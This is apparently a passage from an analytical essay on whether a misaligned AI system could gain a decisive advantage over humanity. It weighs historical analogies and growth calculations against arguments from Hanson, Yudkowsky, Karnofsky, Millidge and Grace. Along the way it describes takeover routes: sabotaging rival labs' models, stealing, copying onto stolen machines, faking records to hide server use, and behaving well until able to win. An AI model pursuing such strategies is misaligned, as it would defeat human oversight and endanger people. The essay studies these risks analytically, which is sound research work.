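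In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools, which would help his team build still better ones. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. Hanson points out that few people have had such a head start in such an important technology, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Yudkowsky replies that the team produced only a tiny part of the progress it relied on. If a group produces 1% of the progress it uses, making its own work 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%. The case is therefore weak evidence about an AI system that could do most of its own research.

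Hanson's claim about separate skills looks weaker than when he made it. A company can now train one model that writes programs, proves theorems and solves physics problems, without building a separate part for each. But several rival companies can train similar models, so this does not help a single project pull ahead.

The story of the blacksmith also leaves out that the regions that industrialised first came to dominate much of the rest of the world, even though no craftsman ever owned industry. By 1913 Britain had less than 3% of the world's population but ruled almost a quarter of it. Its steamships and guns had easily beaten China's forces in the war of 1839 to 1842. Britain never gained that kind of power over Germany or the United States, which adopted the same machines within a few decades and eventually produced more than Britain.

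So the lesson for AI depends on what an AI project resembles. A company that buys its chips and electricity from others, and whose rivals can copy its methods within months, is much like the blacksmith. A government that took over the leading laboratories and stopped other countries from buying chips would be more like industrial Britain, able to dominate countries without the technology but not those that had it. A group of allied countries that controlled nearly all the world's chips would be more like industrial Europe as a whole. An AI system acting for itself would start with even less than the company, unless it could take control of its owner's resources.

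### Four years with the only atomic bombs

Nuclear weapons gave the United States the kind of lead that people fear in AI. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT, and only the United States had them from the summer of 1945 until August 1949.

America did not use this monopoly to take control of the world. In 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 with Soviet support. That June the Soviet Union cut off the land routes to West Berlin, and America and its allies flew in food and coal for almost a year.

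A shortage of bombs was one reason for this restraint. America had only about nine in 1946 and about fifty in 1948, and a large team needed days to assemble each one. In a discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one contributor argues that people wrongly credit the bomb's suddenness to physics alone, because making enough uranium and plutonium was a large part of the achievement. Another objects that this explains away an obvious leap. The physics did suddenly make a single bomb far more powerful, but the first contributor is right about military power, which grew only as fast as factories could supply the material.

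The bomb was also a smaller advance on older methods than its power suggests. In March 1945, about 300 American aircraft burned much of Tokyo with ordinary firebombs and killed perhaps 100,000 people, roughly as many as died at Hiroshima. Grace reports that nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives for the same destructive power, though the estimates are very uncertain. And with a few dozen bombs, the United States could not have stopped the Soviet army from marching into western Europe, or governed a defeated Soviet Union.

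The United States also held back from exploiting its nuclear monopoly because of what Americans wanted. They had just fought a long war and were bringing their soldiers home. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it would not accept international control of atomic weapons, but few leaders were willing to do so. A misaligned AI system might not share that reluctance. The monopoly is therefore stronger evidence that a large lead in one weapon takes time to become usable power than that whoever has such a lead will always hold back.

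### Conquest by a few hundred men

Small groups have sometimes taken over much larger societies. Hernán Cortés invaded Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Two years later he captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro seized the ruler of the Inca Empire with 168 men.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses these conquests to argue that a modest lead in technology and strategy can be enough for a military takeover, because the winners can use the people they are conquering against one another. He considers it too simple to assume that nobody can take over the world without first having more power than everyone else combined, which would require starting out as a superpower or growing much faster than the rest of the world.

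The most common objection is that disease helped the Spanish win. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* reports that smallpox killed thousands in Tenochtitlan and badly weakened its army before the city fell. An epidemic, probably also smallpox, may have killed the previous Inca ruler and so set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Without these epidemics, the same few hundred men might have failed.

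Kokotajlo answers with a third case, in which disease gave the invaders no advantage. In the early sixteenth century the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque set out to control trade in the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. He captured Goa in India, Malacca in what is now Malaysia and Hormuz at the mouth of the Persian Gulf. His opponents had gunpowder and had long been exposed to the same diseases as the Portuguese. One critic replies that Albuquerque took ports and did not conquer civilizations. This objection is fair, because an island or a harbour is much easier to hold from the sea than an empire.

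Local allies are a more interesting objection, because they made the Spanish force much larger. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. He came back with about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local soldiers, many from Tlaxcala, a state that had been fighting the Aztecs for decades. One could describe the fall of the city as a victory for Tlaxcala with Spanish help. Yet Spain ended up ruling the whole country, including its former allies.

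For Kokotajlo's argument, recruiting allies counts as part of how Cortés took power. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to help him at each step, and by the time his aims were plain, he was too strong to remove. The East India Company found allies in Bengal in a similar way. An AI system that offered one country or company an advantage over its rivals might get the same kind of help.

The Spanish cases are weak evidence of how often such conquests succeed, because people remember Cortés for winning. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida to attempt his own conquest, and only four members of the expedition got back to Mexico. The invaders also had a kingdom behind them that could send more ships, and Spain needed another forty years after Pizarro's coup to defeat the last independent Inca state. The Spaniards' advantages over the Aztecs and Incas were steel, horses, ships and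 experience, not greater intelligence. Pizarro could copy Cortés's tactic of taking the ruler hostage, while the Incas seem to have known nothing of what had happened in Mexico. The conquests are evidence of what knowledge and cunning can do against people who have never met the weapons or the tactics. AI developers, governments and rival AI systems would know much more about one another than the Aztecs and Incas knew about the Spaniards.

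### How long do secrets last?

A technological lead usually lasts until rivals steal the technology, copy it or develop it themselves. Eighteenth-century Britain made it illegal for skilled textile workers to emigrate. Samuel Slater left anyway in 1789, having memorized the designs of the spinning machines. By 1793 he and his partners had a mill running in Rhode Island, about twenty years after the first such mill in England.

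The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had given the Soviet Union details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. The bombing of Hiroshima had also revealed the most valuable fact, that an atomic bomb would work. The CIA had thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet test, so it overestimated how long the American lead would last.

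Keeping a discovery secret does not stop others from making it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented an encryption method that lets strangers communicate privately without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, but three researchers in America independently invented the same method in 1977 and published it.

Recent discoveries by AI systems have come much closer together. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which a solver must set many true-or-false variables to satisfy a long list of conditions. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest puzzles must double whenever the puzzle grows by some fixed number of variables. *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a refutation by its AI on 26 October 2026. Anthropic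 then posted its own. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), one of its internal models had found the central idea on 16 October without human input. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

The second case could matter more for power, since anyone who can break encryption can read other people's secrets. On 5 December, the two companies announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) that they had independently found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. They told the American government first and are keeping their methods secret. They say newer American encryption standards are unaffected, so the methods will become less useful as people switch to those standards.

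Near-simultaneous discovery suggests that neither company is far ahead. The two have similar chips, read the same published research and hire from the same small group of people. If a problem becomes solvable once a model reaches a certain level of ability, a company that is a year ahead should solve it about a year earlier. If a rival were equally likely to repeat a discovery at any time in the following year, it would have a 1 in 12 chance of doing so within a month, and a 1 in 144 chance of doing so twice in a row.

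That calculation makes the evidence look stronger than it is. People notice discoveries that coincide, and a company that has not made one has nothing to announce. OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, and Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, without a rival announcing the same result at the same time. But publication ended both races, so nobody can tell how long the other company would have needed. OpenAI may also have found its refutation well before releasing it, and the joint statement about encryption does not show which company found the weaknesses first. A third group, such as an intelligence agency, would have had good reason to keep quiet if it had found them earlier. Both coincidences also involved the same two companies within a few weeks, in mathematics, where AI systems have improved unusually fast.

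A short lead is reassuring only if little can happen during it. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagines researchers running on computers at ten thousand times human speed. A fifty-minute lead would give them almost a year of work. Amodei's range for powerful AI is lower, at 10 to 100 times human speed. At the top of that range, a ten-day lead would give an AI system nearly three years of thinking, but it would still have only ten days to run experiments, build anything or win over allies.

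## Could a misaligned AI system gain a decisive advantage?

To take control of the world, a misaligned AI system would need more power than everyone who opposed it. This could happen in three ways. A single system could improve so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world combined. Many systems, each no smarter than a capable person, could act together against people. Or people could gradually hand over money, jobs and decisions to AI systems until they could no longer take them back.

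These routes require very different returns to intelligence. A single system needs steep returns, both for each improvement to lead quickly to further ones and for the added ability to bring power before rivals catch up. A large group of systems could succeed without superhuman intelligence if its power grew with its numbers and its members worked together. A gradual loss of control only requires AI systems to be slightly better or cheaper than people, so that those who rely on AI do better than those who don't.

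### Can one project outgrow everyone else?

Hanson doubts that a single AI system could gain a decisive advantage. In a 2014 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he reviews Bostrom's book and questions a scenario he calls a local explosion. In this scenario, a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources builds a machine that at first usually loses to one person with ordinary tools, but within weeks is strong enough to take over the world. Hanson accepts that smarter machines may greatly speed up economic growth, but he asks how one small project could innovate faster than the rest of the world, which is already innovating as well as it can.

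In Yudkowsky's feedback loop, better software makes it easier to write still better software. This doesn't by itself settle whether a misaligned AI system could gain a decisive advantage, because rival projects would benefit too. Digital minds have advantages over human ones, such as speed and easy copying, but so does every other company's software. A project that sells its discoveries lets rivals use and learn from them, but if it keeps them to itself, it loses the revenue it needs to grow.

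A system could also grow by stealing. In the passage from *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson says the system would then have to be better at theft than the rest of the world is at protecting itself, and the rest of the world includes other AI systems. He compares the whole scenario to a comic book about a super-villain with a secret laboratory.

In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson argued that the scenario needs three things that are each quite rare: a very large single advance, a technology that improves abilities broadly, and a powerful technology that one project keeps secret for a long time. If each had a one in ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. One reader replied that the first two probably go together, since a system that could improve itself would also advance quickly. If they always did, the chance would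 be one in a hundred.

Hanson also relied on his nine years in AI research, which ended in the 1990s. He had never seen one reasonable choice of overall design do hugely better than another. The transformer is a good counterexample, but Google researchers published it in 2017 and rivals built on it, so its history supports his view that big ideas spread.

### How long would overtaking take?

A simple calculation shows what Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about. Suppose a project has a share f of the world's total capability and grows at a rate g, while everyone else grows at a rate w. After T years the project has f × e^(gT) and the rest of the world has (1 − f) × e^(wT). The two are equal when

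T = ln((1 − f)/f) / (g − w)

If the project starts with 1% of the total, everyone else together has 99 times as much, and ln(99) is 4.60. Doubling every three years is a growth rate of 0.231 per year, and doubling every year is a rate of 0.693, a difference of 0.462. If everyone else doubles every three years and the project doubles every year, the project catches up after 4.60/0.462, or about ten years. If the project doubles every month, it catches up in about seven months.

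| Project's starting share | Doubles every year | Doubles every six months | Doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8 years | 1.9 years | 3.3 months |
| 1% | 9.9 years | 4.0 years | 6.8 months |
| 0.1% | 14.9 years | 6.0 years | 10.2 months |

The project's starting size matters much less than its growth rate. Starting with a tenth of the resources adds only about five years at the slower rate and three and a half months at the fastest. The project's small start is therefore not a strong objection to a local explosion. Hanson's argument about how fast it could grow is much stronger.

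Catching up with everyone else combined would not give the project control, because its opponents would still be as strong as it was. To become ten times as strong as them, a project that started with 1% would need about 15 years if it doubled yearly or ten months if it doubled monthly. The calculation also treats capability as one quantity and assumes constant growth rates. If the research returns parameter r stayed above 1, the project's growth would accelerate and it would catch up sooner.

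The project takes longer to catch up if everyone else can copy its improvements. If copying closes half the gap between the two growth rates, the time to draw level doubles to 20 years, or to 14 months for the project that doubles monthly. If copying closes nine tenths of the gap, the time rises to 99 years, or to nearly six years for the project that doubles monthly.

Secrecy would help only if it did not slow the project too much. For example, a company might double every six months if it sells its AI systems, but only every year if it keeps them secret. Starting from 1%, it would need ten years to overtake the world in secret, but eight if it sells the systems and half its growth advantage leaks away. Selling is faster only if less than 60% of the advantage leaks away.

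Rivals may instead learn nothing for a while and then copy the whole method. If a project starts with a 1% share and doubles every month, its share stops rising once everyone else starts doubling every month too.

| Delay before everyone else grows as fast | Project's final share |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 7% |
| 6 months | 37% |
| 12 months | 97% |

In this example, a few more months of secrecy turn a successful company into one that controls nearly everything. If the project doubled only once a year, a 12-month delay would raise its share from 1% to just 1.6%.

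For an AI system to gain a decisive advantage, the AI researcher Beren Millidge writes in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the time it takes to double its capability by improving itself must be much shorter than its lead over its closest rival. He thinks Yudkowsky's early work made this condition seem too easy to meet by assuming that an AI system would think at about the speed of a computer chip, which performs billions of steps a second. Today's systems produce at most a few thousand words or parts of words a second. Training a successor also commonly takes three to six months, so a company with a six-month lead would train only one or two generations before its rival caught up. If each generation doubled the system's capability, the company's share would grow from 1% to between 2% and 4%.

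Millidge leans weakly against a very rapid intelligence explosion, but he admits that he may be relying too much on how AI companies work today. A system that learned new skills while it worked, as people do, would not need to train a successor for each improvement. The programs and tools around a model can also improve much faster than the model itself.

### How much of humanity would it have to match?

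Yudkowsky replies to Hanson that the world is a weaker competitor than it looks, because human groups waste most of their brainpower. He adds that even a scientist concentrating hard uses only part of her brain on the problem, and uses it inefficiently. By his rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second, yet people are terrible at multiplying large numbers in their heads. Kasparov was much more efficient at chess, and could compete with Deep Blue while considering about two moves a second. But his brain had still evolved for other purposes, and later programs played far better than he did.

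If Yudkowsky is right, comparing an AI project's computing power with that of all human brains makes the project's share look far too small. Suppose the project has a ten-thousandth of the world's total thinking power, and doubles its power every year while the rest of the world doubles every three years. By this comparison, it would take 20 years to catch up. But if only one part in 8,000 of everyone else's thinking power is useful for the contest, as in the earlier invented example, the project already has 44% of the useful total and would catch up in about six months.

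This assumes that the project itself wastes nothing. A more serious problem is that human inefficiency gives an AI system no advantage over another company's AI system, so most of Hanson's argument still holds where several companies have similar systems. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes his 2022 remark that leading systems seemed fairly close in ability, and the two leading companies have since made some of the same discoveries within weeks of each other.

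In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, make a case that depends less on one enormous leap in capability. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) says they believe that even an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" would defeat humanity. Raising a human to adulthood takes about 20 years, but an AI system could copy itself almost instantly. The copies could all pursue the same goal, think faster than people and work day and night.

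Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligence to the chess program Stockfish. People can't predict which moves Stockfish will make against a human player, but they can predict that it will win. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should likewise expect to lose a conflict with a much cleverer AI system, even if they can't say how.

In chess, however, both sides start with the same pieces. If Stockfish had only a king and a pawn against a full set, any decent player would beat it. An AI system might begin a conflict with no money, land or army, and the comparison with chess doesn't show how far intelligence would make up for that.

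Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a misaligned AI system could acquire resources by paying people, blackmailing them or breaking into the computers that run power stations and factories. Their example is Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on the social network X. It asked its followers for money to hire a server, and its cryptocurrency holdings grew to more than $50 million. This shows that people will give money to a machine, but $50 million is far from enough for a machine to defeat a government. A review of their book in Lawfare treats it as an open question whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

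### From a lead to control

Even a system much cleverer than its rivals would need time to turn its ability into power. Millidge considers several ways to do this and asks whether each could work before a competitor caught up. Winning elections usually takes years. Earning enough money to buy up the world's chips, or to hire away every rival's staff, would probably also take more than a few months.

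He thinks the fastest way would be a cyberattack on the other AI companies. An attacker could delete their models, or introduce small faults that made new models worse without anyone noticing. Sabotage can slow the others down, so the system doesn't have to out-innovate the world. Theft can be even faster. In the earlier calculation, a project that started with 1% of the world's capability and doubled every year needed ten years to catch up. If it first stole a tenth of what everyone else had, it would need only four and a half.

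Millidge thinks defenders generally have the advantage in computer security, especially if they have good AI systems of their own. But he suspects that a fully developed superintelligence would be very good at attacking computers. A company only six months behind would still have strong defences, but one several years behind might not.

A system with enough time might invent weapons or industrial methods that nobody else had. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a few years. It is much less clear how soon any particular invention would arrive. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* observes that almost nobody has tried to estimate how long a superintelligence would take to develop a given technology, or what resources it would need. Without such estimates, nobody can say whether a six-month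 lead would be long enough to develop these inventions.

### Many minds of ordinary ability

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI systems might not need to be cleverer than people to gain a decisive advantage. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), he imagines a large population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and about an equally large population of AI systems for the same reason.

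He estimates how many copies there could be by comparing the computing needed to train a system with the computing needed to run it. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers that trained the system could then run it for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, which is enough for about 300 million copies to run for a year each. That would be about 6% of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves.

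Those copies could earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the same computers. Karnofsky puts the working-age population at about 5 billion. If the number of copies doubled every six months, it would pass 5 billion in about two years.

The estimate depends heavily on how much computation training takes compared with running. If a human-level system took only 10²⁶ operations to train and still needed 10¹⁴ a second to run, the computers used to train it could run about 30,000 copies for a year. A company may own many more computers than it used to train one system, so the real number could be higher. But 30,000 people with good computer skills would be comparable to a large company, which would not rival humanity.

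This argument does not require steep returns to intelligence, but it does require that a large number of AI systems would together have a lot of power. As with corporations, this is more likely for work that divides easily, such as running thousands of small businesses, than for planning a single strategy.

Karnofsky also openly assumes that the systems want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it, and he leaves the reasons for another essay. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that METR and Redwood Research found large numbers of AI agents coordinating without permission. A revolt would require much more, since systems from different companies would have to agree on a goal worth the risk and hide their plans from people and from any systems that refused to join.

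An obvious objection is that other AI systems would protect us, because no single group should be able to defeat the rest if many companies and governments have them. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power won't help if the AI systems have more in common with each other than with us. The outcome would then depend on the total strength of AI systems compared with that of humans.

His reply works only if most of the systems are on the same side. If one in ten of his 300 million copies turned against people, those 30 million would face 270 million loyal copies and 5 billion people of working age. Millidge compares this with crime. Every society has some ruthless people, but the others can usually contain them. He thinks rogue AI systems would face the same difficulty if enough other systems were on our side and attacking was not much easier than defending.

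Companies may not get such a convenient mixture, since copies of a single model may all respond the same way, as they often did in Vaid's experiments on cheating. A world that relied on several independently trained models would be less likely to lose all its defenders at once, though models trained on similar data might still share faults.

People could also turn off the computers. Karnofsky agrees that this would make a takeover harder, but he expects a large population of AI systems to find a way around it. They might use persuasion or threats to get people to rent property for them, or make a company's records show normal work while they used its servers for something else. He compares them to rebels who behave well until they have a real chance of winning, so a few early incidents might not be enough warning. His examples are plausible, but he admits they are speculative. Each depends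 on many people helping the systems or failing to notice what they are doing.

Building only a few advanced systems might not make people safe either. If most of the world's computers were not running human-level AI, a single system that escaped could copy itself onto rented or stolen machines with little competition. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Having few systems would reduce the number that could rebel, but it would also leave fewer AI defenders to look for any that did.

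### Intelligence without power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that we should measure power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. Technology has made people far more powerful than their ancestors, and AI could make them more powerful still without becoming powerful itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's owners can keep it from gaining power by restricting its permissions, monitoring it, and retaining a way to stop it.

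According to a critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the paper *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that people and organisations will mostly stay in control and that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs. *AI as Normal Technology* says AI's effects on society will be slow because inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them all take time. Its account of work does not cover superintelligent AI, an idea it calls incoherent as people usually describe it.

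Intelligence doesn't guarantee power, since even a brilliant person has little power in prison. But the owners of AI systems have a reason to give them more power. An assistant that can spend money and change files is less safe than one that is only allowed to answer questions, but it is also more useful. Anthropic has already begun to give AI systems more freedom in its own research.

Grace makes a similar argument about what AI systems would lack, and thinks they would find it much harder than people do to build up power through ordinary work. They start without money, and their owners will probably keep anything they earn, since a machine doesn't need wages to do its job. They may also have no legal right to own property, make contracts or vote. They could still gain influence in small ways, for example by writing an advertisement that pleases their employer and also slightly helps their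 own goals.

Lack of trust is another disadvantage for an independent AI system. An employer loses something if the system does slightly the wrong thing, but also if it is perfectly reliable and the employer can't tell, because he then has to check its work or give the job to someone else. Grace expects many important jobs to go to people with simpler AI tools unless the independent system is much better.

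She adds that the amount of AI labour matters as well as its quality. AI systems that were together only slightly more capable than John von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. Most of their work would also go into the tasks people gave them. If AI did 20% of the world's mental work and secretly spent 1% of that on gaining power, the plot would have 0.2% of the world's mental effort behind it. In the overtaking calculation, it would need about 13 years to catch up even if it doubled every year.

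Karnofsky's picture of patient rebels is a good reply to Grace's argument. A system that expects people to catch it may devote no resources to gaining power for years, then use everything it controls once it can win, so the 1% could become 100% in a day. The argument would still hold if the systems could not tell when they were strong enough, or could not agree on when to act.

Grace also questions whether most goals make a takeover worth trying. She gives the example that controlling the universe might help her find a good romance, but would take an absurd amount of effort for that purpose. A system whose only goal is to win its current chess game has no reason to spend years collecting resources. She acknowledges that a takeover would take much less effort for a system that could easily defeat humanity. So the returns to intelligence affect both whether a misaligned system could take over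 and whether it would have reason to try.

### Losing control gradually

People could lose control gradually without any AI system plotting to take it or being much cleverer than they are. Suppose some companies let AI systems make nearly all their decisions, and as a result grow ten percentage points a year faster than companies that keep human managers. If they start with 10% of the market, they will have half of it after 22 years. This doesn't require any system to double its ability in a month or any company to keep a secret. Slower companies could catch up by copying the faster ones, but they would then give up human control too. Imitation therefore speeds up this kind of change, even though it makes a local explosion harder.

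At first, the owners of these companies could still replace their AI systems, but that would become harder as fewer people understood the business and as competitors became more dependent on AI. Millidge worries that AI systems that put some of their effort into helping people will lose out to systems that put all of it into growth. He also notes that with many systems, people can learn from early failures and build better ones, whereas they would have no second chance if a single system took over.

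Owning AI systems may not be enough to keep control. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Millidge, 2024) compares AI's owners with the aristocrats of the early Industrial Revolution, who owned most of the important capital and controlled the political system when industry needed huge investments in factories, railways and canals. Despite these advantages, they lost power in the countries that industrialised, often peacefully, while many of the countries where they kept it remained poor and fell behind.

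The comparison shows that people who own the old sources of wealth can lose control of a new economy. But the aristocrats lost power to merchants, manufacturers and workers who could own property, form political parties and vote. AI systems can't do any of these things unless people let them. Some noble families stayed very rich. The Grosvenors, for example, still own a large part of central London. These families kept their wealth because laws made by other people continued to protect it. Humans who owned AI companies might similarly depend on the decisions of AI systems.

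Grace thinks slow change would help people stay in control. If AI came to do most of the world's mental labour over several decades, people would gain a lot of experience dealing with systems that tried to grab power. But experience is useful only if people can act on it. A general who learns that his AI system sometimes disobeys could take it out of service, but he may hesitate if the enemy relies on a faster one.
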